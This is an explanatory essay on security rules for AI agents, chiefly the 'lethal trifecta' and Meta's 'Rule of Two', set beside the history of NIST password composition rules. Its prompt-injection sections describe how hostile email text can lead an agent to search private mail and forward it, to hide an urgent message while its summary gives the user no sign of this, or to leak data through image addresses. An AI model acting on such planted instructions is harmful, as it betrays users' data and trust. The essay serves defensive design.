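# How simple security rules for AI agents spread, become policy and fail

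## AI agents, prompt injection and the rules of thumb that followed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to read mail, run code or send requests. Companies and private users now give agents access to inboxes, code repositories and payment systems. This exposes the agents to prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions in text that it should have treated only as data. Nobody has a complete defence, so practitioners have shared short rules of thumb about which agents are too dangerous to deploy. The two best known are the "lethal trifecta" and the "Agents Rule of Two", which both date from 2025 and can each be stated in one sentence.

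### Models, tools and context windows

A language model on its own only continues a text. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of a model that receives "the cat sat on the" and almost certainly suggests "mat". If a user asks such a model to arrange a meeting, it can only list the steps. The user has to carry them out and becomes the model's hands, as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*.

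A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as "search mail" or "send mail", that the model calls by writing a request in an agreed format. The software around the model, known as the harness or scaffolding, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is finished. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

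The US standards agency NIST defines an agent system more formally in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools for "discretionary actions". Discretion separates an agent from an ordinary program. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, illustrates the difference with an invoice system. A conventional payment program stops when it reaches a subscription renewal, because its rules do not cover renewals. An agent may notice that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, infer that renewing it would keep the invoices moving, and try to pay. It would then be agreeing to a contract nobody asked it to sign, even if the vendor and the amount were both within its limits.

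The model can take into account only what is in its context window, which is one long sequence of text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and then whatever the tools return. A new session starts with a fresh context window.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the common way to connect tools to agents. A developer builds one MCP server for a service such as a mail account or code repository, and any assistant that supports the standard can use it. Monthly downloads of MCP's software kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

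### An email assistant reads a hostile message

An assistant that manages one person's inbox might be able to read new mail, search old mail and send mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with a very similar example called Email-Bot.

The user asks for a summary of the mail that came in overnight. The harness runs the mail-reading tool and copies the text of every new message into the context window. One message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to look up some private correspondence and forward it. If the model treats that instruction as part of its job, it calls the search tool to find the correspondence, then the send tool to forward it. Security specialists call that last step exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

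The assistant used permissions it already had to read, search and send, so the stranger needed no password and no bug in the mail program. The user may not find out, since the summary that comes back can look normal.

In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The finding shows that the attack exists outside laboratories, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The hidden text could lead an assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent, which would push the person to open it. Even an assistant that cannot send anything could do this harm. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lesser consequences that its rule does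 not claim to prevent.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore it

Developers try to prevent prompt injection by telling the model whose text to obey, which helps somewhat. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this cannot fully prevent it. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. It has no separate places for instructions and data. A label such as "what follows is only data" is just more tokens, so it changes the odds of what the model does next without ruling anything out.

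Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form passes an attacker's text to a database as if it were part of a command. Parameterised queries fix this in databases because the program sends the command and the user's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C thinks the analogy is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent fix for language models, where there is nowhere to apply one. David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into misusing its powers. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and says an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use one for the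 job. The disagreement is mostly about the name, because Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, also says that nobody knows how to prevent the attack with complete reliability.

Even if somebody invented a cleaner way to separate instructions from data, it probably wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, points out that agents are useful partly because they follow instructions they come across, as when they learn to use a service from its documentation. A model that ignored every instruction in its data would be safe from prompt injection but unable to do a good part of its work. Something therefore has to decide which new instructions an agent should follow, and agents have no established mechanism for this.

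In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user talks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as merely an embarrassment for the model's vendor.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them succeeded, roughly 3%. In most scenarios an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, similar to the inbox example above, a user asks for urgent mail and the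 attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew the exact action they had to cause. A stranger emailing an inbox usually lacks this information, so these rates do not describe ordinary email traffic. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The models also date from late 2025. Gray Swan has held further rounds since, the latest in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

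### Rules of thumb, structural limits, detectors and requirements

Advice on the problem tends to run together four things that work quite differently.

A rule of thumb is a short security rule that someone can apply without analysing the particular system, such as "Don't let one assistant read strangers' mail, see private mail and send mail." Applying the rule takes a minute, but it has no effect unless somebody acts on the answer, for instance by taking a tool away.

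Taking a tool away is a structural limit, a restriction that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. If the mail server refuses every recipient outside the company, a hijacked assistant can't email private messages to outsiders, however many times it tries. But people can still set the limit badly, and the software will enforce whatever list of recipients they give it.

A detector, by contrast, is a classifier or other model meant to recognise attacks. For the email assistant, it might scan each incoming message for text that looks like a command, but it will miss some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that having a second language model approve the first one's actions does not solve this problem, because an attacker can target the second model too.

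A requirement is a rule that an organisation must follow because of a law, standard, contract, insurer or internal policy. The term covers any technique, so an insurer could require either a structural limit or a detector that barely works.

One measure can fall under several of these headings. Human approval is a rule of thumb when a blog post recommends it, a structural limit when software holds every outgoing message until someone approves it, and a requirement when a supplier contract demands it. Even when software enforces approval, its value depends on the person noticing what is wrong.

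Much specialist guidance emphasizes structural limits. David C wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, than on keeping hostile text away from the model. OpenAI separates enforced controls from advisory checks and says that an advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not occur automatically. Neither rejects detectors, but both object to designs that have no other protection when the detector fails.

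### The rules now in circulation

Six short rules turn up again and again in this guidance:

- **The lethal trifecta:** avoid any agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.
- **The Rule of Two:** an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties in one session, namely untrusted input, sensitive access, and the power to change state or communicate externally.
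- **Human approval:** a person must confirm an agent's action before it happens.
- **Allow-lists:** an agent may use only the destinations or actions on a fixed list.
- **Least privilege:** give each component, user or process only the permissions its task needs.
- **"99% is a failing grade":** do not rely on a detector that misses even one attack in a hundred.

Least privilege is by far the oldest of these rules, but it fits the definition of a rule of thumb badly because applying it requires someone to work out what the task needs. The developer of a phone app with a fixed purpose can do that once. An agent gets its task from a sentence the user typed, and what it needs can change partway through. The invoice agent, for example, needed permission to make payments, and the same permission let it attempt the renewal. The trifecta and the Rule of Two require less analysis, since a developer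 can check them against a list of the agent's tools and inputs. Meta says explicitly that its rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade. Two months earlier the failing grade had been 95%, so the exact number is not meant literally, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. If a detector stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes *n* attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

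Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. The same message sent a hundred times may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts. A defender who notices the failures can also cut the attacker off, which is one reason David C recommends logging failed tool calls. Still, in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successes against every model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, as they would if each attempt had the same small chance of success.

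People keep proposing other rules. David C singles out one from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a stranger has no right to search the user's mail, so an assistant reading a stranger's message should not have that right either.

These rules are all plausible, but their proponents have offered little else to support them. Willison supports the trifecta with a long list of products in which researchers found flaws that let attackers steal data. The list is good evidence that the problem is real, but weaker evidence that people who learn the rule build safer agents. Meta supports the Rule of Two with hypothetical agents, including a travel assistant and an internal coding agent. It is therefore unclear why practitioners adopt such rules on the strength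 of an argument and some examples. Part of the pressure comes from MCP, which lets users combine tools from different sources. Willison objects that this leaves security decisions to people who cannot reasonably be expected to make them.

Security rules for AI agents may already be turning into requirements. NIST asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most repeated requests in the filings included least privilege, a deterministic enforcement layer and human oversight scaled to risk. Developers can ignore a rule from one person's blog post when it doesn't fit, but they usually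 can't once it is on an auditor's checklist.

It is hard to tell whether a rule works. If an agent follows the Rule of Two and suffers no breach, the reason may be the rule, a robust model, or a lack of attacks. Earlier rules about what a password must contain raised the same problem.

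## Password composition rules: from rough estimate to requirement to prohibition

A composition rule requires a password to mix character types, such as capitals, digits and symbols. In 2017, newspapers reported that Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, had written the rule and eventually apologised. His document came out in 2004, not 2003 as they reported, and the appendix they blamed does not mention the 90-day password changes they also attributed to him. Burr and two co-authors had warned in print that people would satisfy composition rules in predictable ways, but organisations adopted the rule anyway. NIST advised against it only in 2017 and ruled it out in 2025.

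### Random passwords at the Defense Department

Nearly twenty years before Burr's document, Brand and Makey (1985) recommended in *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* that computers holding classified or other sensitive information generate random passwords for users to memorise. They wrote that many of the passwords people made up were easy to guess. A randomly generated password avoids this problem without a composition rule.

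Brand and Makey still had to decide how long the password should be. Suppose that an attacker can make *R* guesses per day, that the password stays in use for *L* days, and that the computer picks from *S* equally likely passwords. The chance *P* that the attacker guesses right is then

P = (L × R) / S

Brand and Makey's worked example used measurements from a real network. Over a 300-baud line, a slow telephone connection, an attacker could make about 8.5 guesses a minute, or 12,240 a day. They were willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of a correct guess. An attacker could make about 2.24 million guesses in six months, so the computer must pick from about 2.24 trillion possible passwords. That takes 8.72 random letters, which they rounded up to nine. A password used for a full year needs 8.94 letters, which also rounds up to nine.

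Changing a password twice as often therefore adds about as much protection as making it a fifth of a letter longer. Brand and Makey noticed this and wrote that lifetime was not the critical factor, as long as people changed their passwords at least once a year. They recommended a one-year maximum mainly because someone might have captured a password unnoticed. They also suggested leaving exact values to local security managers, who knew their own systems.

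The equation works because the machine makes every password equally likely. When people choose their own passwords, some are far more common than others, so dividing the number of guesses by the number of possible passwords no longer gives the attacker's chance of success.

### What Appendix A contains

*Electronic Authentication Guideline* (NIST Special Publication 800-63; Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006) was for US federal agencies whose users log in over a network, but other organisations could also choose to use it. Its Appendix A deals with password strength.

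Version 1.0 came out in June 2004, according to the list of corrections in the April 2006 edition. A January 2004 draft had much the same appendix (NIST, 2004). Burr may have written most of it in 2003, which would explain why press reports give that year.

The guideline has four levels of assurance, and a password is enough on its own only at the lower two. At Level 1, an attacker who knows only the user's name must have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the password at the login page over the password's lifetime. At Level 2, the limit is 1 in 16,384. A composition rule is one of several ways to meet this requirement, along with longer passwords, random passwords and a limit on failed logins. Burr and colleagues wrote that they wanted to give designers flexibility. They suggested that a system could score each password and accept any that scored high enough, "as an alternative to imposing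 some arbitrary specific set of rules".

Neither Appendix A nor the sections that set the login requirements for each level contain the 90-day password change rule that Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, and other journalists attributed to Burr. The guideline does not address how long a password may last at Level 1. The appendix mentions scheduled changes only in its examples, where one imaginary system changes passwords every ten years and another every two.

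The two-year example shows that frequent password changes mattered little to the calculation. Users pick passwords of at least eight characters under a composition rule, and the system rejects common words and locks an account for a day after six failed attempts. An attacker gets 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 guesses in two years, while the Level 2 odds would allow about 65,000, which would take about thirty years at six guesses a day.

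The appendix's scores rest on the assumption that passwords resemble ordinary English, which Burr and colleagues called a "big assumption". They would have preferred to use a large collection of passwords that people had chosen under different rules, but they had none, so they warned readers not to treat the scoring as more than "a very rough rule of thumb". They expected people to put the capital letter at the start and the symbol at the end, or to write "$" for "s". They also thought that rules forcing passwords to look highly random would backfire, because people would write the passwords down and stick them to the monitor.

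### From a score to a number of guesses

The score is measured in bits. A password with *k* bits is supposed to be as hard to guess as a random pick from 2ᵏ possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

| Feature of the password | Bits |
|---|---|
| First character | 4 |
| Characters 2 to 8 | 2 each |
| Characters 9 to 20 | 1.5 each |
| Characters from 21 onwards | 1 each |
| Composition rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters | 6 |
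| Check against a large dictionary of common passwords | up to 6, falling to 0 at 20 characters |

Take a website that requires nine characters, including a capital, a small letter, a digit and a symbol, and has no dictionary check. The score is

4 + (7 × 2) + 1.5 + 6 = 25.5 bits

The formula then treats the password as a random pick from 2²⁵·⁵ possibilities, about 47 million. To keep the attacker's chance below 1 in 1,024, the site may allow one guess for every 1,024 possibilities, which is 2¹⁵·⁵, or about 46,300 guesses over the life of the password. At Level 2 the limit is 2¹¹·⁵, or about 2,900.

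Without the composition rule, the score drops to 19.5 bits and the permitted guesses drop to 724 and 45. The rule adds six bits, a factor of 64, so a site that adopted it could let an attacker guess 64 times as often and still meet the same odds on paper. Burr and colleagues thought the rule's benefit was "probably modest", and they had no data on passwords chosen under such rules from which to derive the six bits.

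The calculation also assumes that the site limits failed guesses. *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, by Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, cites a survey by J. Bonneau and S. Preibusch in which the vast majority of popular websites, including eBay and Amazon, did not. On a site without a limit, a score of 25.5 bits doesn't meet either level, because the attacker can keep guessing.

### Why Shannon entropy does not measure guessability

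The figures for individual characters come from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon showed people pieces of English text and asked them to guess the next letter. The first letter is hard to guess, and later ones get easier because the earlier letters narrow down the word. From the results Shannon estimated the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits per letter needed to write the text down as compactly as possible. If a source produces each possible message *x* with probability *p(x)*, its entropy is

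H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

This is an average over all the passwords people might choose, but an attacker starts with the most common one and works down the list.

For example, suppose that 10% of a site's users choose "123456" and the other 90% are spread evenly over about a million other passwords (2²⁰). The entropy is about 18.5 bits, which the formula equates with a random pick from roughly 360,000 possibilities. This greatly overstates the site's security at the start of an attack, because it puts the first guess's chance of success at 1 in 360,000 when the true chance is 1 in 10. It understates security later on, because it implies that 360,000 guesses would break every account when they would break only about 41%.

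The first few password guesses account for a large share of the successful ones, whereas the prompt injection attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' competition succeeded at a steady rate.

Burr and colleagues also discuss min-entropy, which depends only on the most common password and is 3.3 bits in the invented example. At Level 2 they required at least 10 bits of min-entropy, and estimated that a site could reach this by rejecting anything on a list of at least 50,000 common passwords. The January draft had conceded that a measure based on min-entropy would arguably be closer to the risk of a break-in. Weir and colleagues trace the theoretical objection back to a paper that J. L. Massey gave at a 1994 conference. Burr and colleagues used Shannon's figures because they were at least a plausible starting point for a "ballpark" estimate.

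### Weir's test on 32 million stolen passwords

Somebody broke into the website of RockYou, which made applications for Facebook and MySpace, and posted more than 32 million of its users' passwords online. Weir and colleagues used them in 2010 to test the formula. They shuffled the list, split it into blocks of a million, and ranked the passwords in five of the blocks by how often they occurred. They then tried the ranked passwords, most common first, on a different block. To imitate minimum-length rules, they looked separately at passwords of at least seven, eight, nine and ten characters.

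They then gave the attacker as many guesses as the formula allows. If the formula were right, the attack would crack about 0.1% of passwords at Level 1 and 0.006% at Level 2.

| Minimum length | Score (bits) | Guesses permitted at Level 1 | Cracked | Guesses permitted at Level 2 | Cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 64 | 3.21% | 4 | 0.98% |
| 8 | 18 | 256 | 6.04% | 16 | 2.19% |
| 9 | 19.5 | 724 | 7.19% | 45 | 2.92% |
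| 10 | 21 | 2,048 | 7.12% | 128 | 2.63% |

At Level 1, the attack did 33 to 74 times better than the formula allows. Raising the minimum length from seven characters to nine made the result worse, because the number of guesses allowed under the formula grew faster than the difficulty of guessing a password.

The Level 2 columns are a slightly unfair test of the guideline, because Level 2 required a min-entropy that none of these passwords had to meet. Weir and colleagues therefore ran the attack again with a blacklist of 50,000 banned passwords and a seven-character minimum. The blacklist helped a great deal, but the formula was still wrong. The attack cracked 0.848% of passwords at Level 1 and 0.058% at Level 2, about nine times the permitted share in each case.

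The predictions about human behaviour held up much better than the scores. Among passwords of seven or more characters with a digit in them, 64% had the digits at the end and another 21% were all digits. Of the seven-letter strings containing capitals, 89% were either all capitals or had only the first letter capitalised. In seven-character passwords with a symbol, the most common pattern by a wide margin was six letters followed by the symbol. Weir and colleagues point out that "Password!1" satisfies every composition rule discussed so far.

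They did not find composition rules useless, however. Passwords with a symbol resisted even the first thousand guesses much better than passwords with only a digit or a capital. But people who add symbols without being told to may be more careful. RockYou's users did not all face the same policy, so the data can't separate the effect of a rule from the habits of people who already complied with it. The accounts were also for social games, and people may choose better passwords for a bank.

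### Kelley's experiment with seven policies

In their 2012 paper *Guess again (and again and again)*, Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning the rules themselves. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave most of them the same scenario, in which attackers had broken into their email provider and they needed a new password that met the provider's new rules. Two days later, the researchers emailed participants to ask them to come back and log in. The study collected 12,000 passwords under seven policies.

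Four of the policies matter most here:

- at least eight characters, with nothing else required
- at least eight characters, with all four character types and a dictionary check
- at least eight characters, with a blacklist of five billion likely guesses
- at least sixteen characters, with nothing else required

Kelley and colleagues studied a different attacker from Burr's: a thief who has stolen a site's file of scrambled passwords. Such a thief can test guesses on their own computers without being locked out, so the study considered attacks of up to 50 trillion guesses. Running those attacks would have been impractical, so the researchers wrote a program that calculates how many guesses a known cracking method would need to reach each password.

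| Policy | Cracked after a billion guesses | Cracked by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Eight characters | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| Eight characters, four types and dictionary | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| Eight characters, large blacklist | 2.9% | 31.0% |
| Sixteen characters | 9.5% | 14.6% |

The composition rule did better in these results than its later reputation would suggest. It had the lowest share of cracked passwords at a billion guesses. The dictionary check doesn't explain this, because the attack cracked significantly more passwords in a group that had the same check but no composition rule. The sixteen-character minimum did better only against a stronger attacker, at a trillion guesses.

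The better argument against the rule is that it burdens users. In an earlier analysis of much of the same data, the researchers had found the sixteen-character policy easier to use by many measures. Of the people who had to mix four character types, 52% said they had stored or written down their password, compared with at most 37% under any other policy. When the same researchers surveyed users of Carnegie Mellon University's email system, which imposed the same composition rule and dictionary check, the figure was 59%. Burr and colleagues had predicted this behavior too.

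Kelley and colleagues also tested Appendix A's scoring. It gives the composition policy and the sixteen-character policy the same 30 bits, although the attack eventually cracked nearly twice as many passwords under the composition policy. But it sorted the policies into three broad groups in the right order, at least for very large attacks. They concluded that it had more or less succeeded as the "rough rule of thumb" it was presented as. Weir and colleagues, by contrast, had found that it gave defenders no useful information about security. The two findings are compatible, because a score can rank policies roughly without giving a reliable number of guesses, which Level 1 and Level 2 depended on.

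Kelley and colleagues picked out 206 passwords that met the full composition rule although their owners had been working under other policies. The attack cracked 25.8% of these, compared with 40.9% of the passwords created under the rule. People who comply voluntarily pick stronger passwords than people who are forced to. If the same is true of length, Weir's RockYou figures make minimum lengths look more effective than they would be in practice.

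### Forced changes

Brand and Makey's case for expiry was that a thief may have a password without anybody knowing, and changing it shuts the thief out. In their scheme the computer generated the new password at random, so the old one gave no clue to it. When people choose their own replacements, the thief can try small variations on the old password.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter made the first large study of this problem. Using more than 7,700 accounts, they tested how hard it would be for an attacker who had already captured an expired password to guess its replacement. This is the right test because expiry is meant to protect accounts whose passwords have been captured. Measuring only the general strength of new passwords would not be enough, since a password that is hard for a stranger to guess can be easy for someone who knows the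 previous one.

Weir and colleagues may have found the same habit in the RockYou list. People put a digit after a symbol much more often than the reverse, possibly because they were used to raising a number at the end of the password each time a system made them change it. Later research suggests that making passwords expire does little for an organisation's security, largely because people manage their passwords so predictably.

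### Burr's regret, and whether the advice suited its time

In August 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Burr, by then retired, in which he regretted much of the work. Reilly reports that Burr said the advice "just drives people bananas" and that people still don't pick good passwords. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr had looked for empirical data, found none, and was under pressure to finish. Most of the advice came from a white paper written in the 1980s, according to Alphr's *Much of what I did, I regret*.

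That paper could be Brand and Makey's guideline or *Password Usage* (1985), a federal standard that NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, published seven weeks later. If it was the guideline, its secondary recommendation of regular password changes became normal practice, but its main recommendation of random passwords did not.

Several people have defended the old advice as a product of its period. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) says that password rules arose from past security concerns. This is a reasonable defence of expiry. When computers were slow, cracking a stolen password could take months, and somebody who changed it every month might replace it before the thief had cracked it. Faster computers removed that advantage.

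The defence is weaker for composition rules, because they fail mainly when people are predictable, and people were just as predictable in 2004. Security researchers already knew this. Weir and colleagues recount that in 1978 R. Morris and K. Thompson examined the passwords of about 3,000 users and found that a dictionary of 250,000 words would crack a third of them. Burr and colleagues also knew it, because they described the predictable patterns in the appendix.

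There was also more research than the coverage of Burr's apology suggested. R. W. Proctor and colleagues had published laboratory experiments in 2002, although Sullivan writes in *A sincere mea culpa in IT?* that Burr had wanted to use the latest research but that there was none. As Kelley and colleagues summarise the experiments, stricter composition requirements produced passwords that were harder to crack but also harder to create and remember. This was some support for giving composition rules a bonus and an early sign of the burden on users, but Burr could not have used it to decide whether the bonus should be six bits or one.

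The record supports a narrower criticism than the one Burr made of himself. The appendix had a clear scope condition, meaning a statement of the threats, systems or period for which a rule is meant to hold. It covered strangers guessing passwords at a login page, on systems that limited guesses, and it labelled its scores as rough. Its fault was turning those scores into exact numbers of permitted guesses. An administrator could also copy "one capital, one digit, one symbol" into a policy without the odds of a correct guess, the guess limit or the warning that the scores were rough.

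Many did copy it. Weir and colleagues doubted that any other document had shaped password policies as much, in government or in private industry. By August 2005, Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) was explaining the scoring and the two sets of odds to government IT workers.

### From "should not" to "shall not"

Weir and colleagues presented their results in October 2010. NIST published a revised guideline in December 2011, which had grown from 54 pages to 109. In *Password scheme design tool*, a message to a mailing list on identity assurance, Morgan (2011) noted that Appendix A still had "a lot of material about password entropy". NIST revised the guideline again in 2013, but Route Fifty's *Remote authentication guidelines updated for a mobile world* (2013) reported that the only substantive changes concerned how agencies check a person's identity at registration. NIST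 had also started a separate handbook, *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* (2009), but withdrew it unfinished in 2016.

NIST reversed its position in June 2017, when it completely rewrote the guideline. The rewrite largely followed advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published in 2015, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog on information security. The new text said that systems *should not* impose composition rules or make people change passwords on a schedule. In a NIST guideline "should not" is a recommendation, so an agency could keep its old rule and still comply. The 2025 revision says *shall not*, which is a requirement, so a system with a composition rule now breaches the guideline that gave such systems six extra bits twenty-one years earlier.

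NIST's 2025 explanation is close to what Burr and colleagues had admitted at the start. Entropy is hard to estimate when people choose their own passwords, so the new appendix relies mainly on length. NIST also points out in the appendix that phishing and software that records keystrokes work just as well against complicated passwords as against simple ones.

The prohibition applies only to organisations that must follow NIST's guidelines or choose to. A private website can still require a capital letter and a symbol, and the payment-card industry's standards still contain password rules. An organisation that answers to more than one authority may therefore face one standard that prohibits a rule and another that requires it.

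### The missing data and who had it

Burr and colleagues explained in the appendix that they relied on Shannon's work on English letters because they could not get enough data on the passwords people really chose. NIST had wanted such data, but the system administrators who had it were "understandably reluctant" to share it. Even the administrators had limited knowledge, because most systems stored passwords only in scrambled form. To find out what users had picked, an administrator had to attack the organisation's own password file and see which passwords could be cracked.

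Website operators were in a better position to measure how people choose passwords. A site receives each new password in readable form when the user sets it, so it could have counted how many people chose the same one or put the symbol at the end. It could have published those totals without revealing anybody's password. But an operator had little to gain from publishing proof that its customers' passwords were weak.

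NIST had asked for real passwords and failed to get them. Researchers eventually got them from the stolen RockYou list, which also gave other attackers a ranked list of likely guesses. Kelley and colleagues then showed that researchers could produce better data without a theft. They paid participants on Mechanical Turk 25 to 55 cents to create a password and 50 to 70 cents to return, which a little over half did. For 12,000 passwords, the payments came to about $6,000 to $11,000, not counting the researchers' time or computers. The same study would have cost more in 2004, because Mechanical Turk did not exist when Burr was writing, but the expense would surely have been a smaller burden than the one the rule later placed on users.

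The lack of data can explain why the estimate was poor in 2004, but not why NIST kept the advice through two revisions between 2010 and 2017, when the evidence was public.

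## What the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two claim

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two rest on assumptions, as NIST's composition rule did. Theirs are mostly about what counts as untrusted, private or external. Both rules are logically sound, but they protect an agent only if the developer has correctly judged what belongs in each category.

### The two rules as published

Willison published the trifecta on his personal blog on 16 June 2025. He wrote the post especially for users who mix tools from different sources, because no vendor can protect them from a combination they assembled themselves.

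Meta published the Rule of Two on its AI blog on 31 October 2025. The post names no authors, but Meta security researcher Mick Ayzenberg shared it on Twitter and later answered criticism of it, according to Willison (2025) in *Prompt injection*.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] "process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "Access to your private data" | [B] "access to sensitive systems or private data" |
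| Effect | Communicating externally in a way that could be used to steal data | [C] "change state or communicate externally" |
| Advice | Avoid the combination entirely | Allow at most two in a session, or supervise the agent |
| Expiry | None | When research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably |

Willison defines the conditions broadly. Untrusted content includes any text or image an attacker controls that might reach the model. External communication includes loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click, because the resulting web request can carry data to whoever runs the server.

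Meta's definitions are broader still. Sensitive systems include production settings and source code, and changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or making a payment. In the competition scenario, a hijacked email agent hides an urgent message by marking it as read. The trifecta does not cover this harm because no data leaves the inbox, but under the Rule of Two the agent has all three properties because marking a message as read changes state. Willison welcomed the addition of state changes, having found that the trifecta left out some of the more harmful things a hijacked agent can do.

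Any agent with the trifecta also has properties A, B and C, so the Rule of Two applies to more agents than the trifecta does. But it is more lenient, because Meta accepts agents with all three properties if they are supervised, and Willison's post makes no such exception.

### The argument from necessary conditions

Let *T* stand for a theft of data by prompt injection, *U* for untrusted content reaching the model, *D* for access to private data, and *E* for an external way out. The trifecta's central premise is that a theft requires all three:

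T → (U ∧ D ∧ E)

It follows that if any one is missing, there can be no theft:

(¬U ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬E) → ¬T

The premise is almost true by definition. A prompt injection must contain an attacker's text, an agent cannot leak data it cannot access, and data that never gets out has not been stolen. The premise therefore needs no experiment to support it, unlike Burr's six-bit bonus for composition rules.

Having all three features makes theft from an agent possible, but doesn't determine how often it will happen. Willison writes that an attacker "can easily trick" such an agent, which is a claim about how models behave, and Dziemian and colleagues found large differences between models.

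Most of the weight falls on the word "missing". A theft needs all three conditions, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them:

Pr(T) ≤ min(Pr(U), Pr(D), Pr(E))

This holds even if the conditions tend to occur together. If the mail server refuses every outside recipient and the agent has no other way to send data out, Pr(E) is zero and so is Pr(T). If a filter keeps hostile text out of 999 sessions in 1,000, theft remains possible in the other one. Meta claims that its rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", which is fair when ordinary software removes a property completely, but not when a developer has only made the property rarer.

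Both rules also assume that harm starts with something the agent reads. In *New prompt injection papers*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a commenter called kloud suggested that the model's own weights could count as an untrusted input. On that view, every agent has property A, and the developer must give up B or C. An agent can also email a private file to the wrong person by mistake, without any attacker. Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats its rule does not address.

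### Email-Bot in three configurations

Meta's inbox assistant, Email-Bot, has all three properties, and Meta describes three ways to take one away.

In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so hostile text from a stranger never reaches the context window. But a friend can forward a hostile message or lose control of an account, so the restriction reduces untrusted input without eliminating it. The user also has to handle everyone else's mail.

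In the [AC] configuration, Email-Bot reads mail from anyone and can send freely, but cannot access sensitive data or systems. Meta's example is a test environment used for training. A bot with a real inbox seems unlikely to qualify, because new mail is both untrusted and private. Password-reset links and medical results arrive in the same inbox as spam, so a bot that reads incoming messages has property B even if it cannot search the archive.

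That leaves [AB], where Email-Bot reads everything but sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This keeps most of the bot's usefulness, but it prevents data theft only if data can't leave any other way. Data could also leave if the program that displays Email-Bot's summaries loads images from web addresses the bot has written. A list of trusted recipients also might not stop a hijacked Email-Bot from sending phishing messages to the user's friends, an attack Meta mentions, because those friends would probably be on the list.

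### The travel, research and coding agents

Meta works through three more invented agents, one for each pair of properties.

The travel assistant [AB] searches the web and holds the private details it needs to book trips. Meta requires a person to confirm every reservation or payment, and allows the assistant to visit only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it constructed itself. The address restriction structurally limits exfiltration, because an agent that can compose an address can put private data in it.

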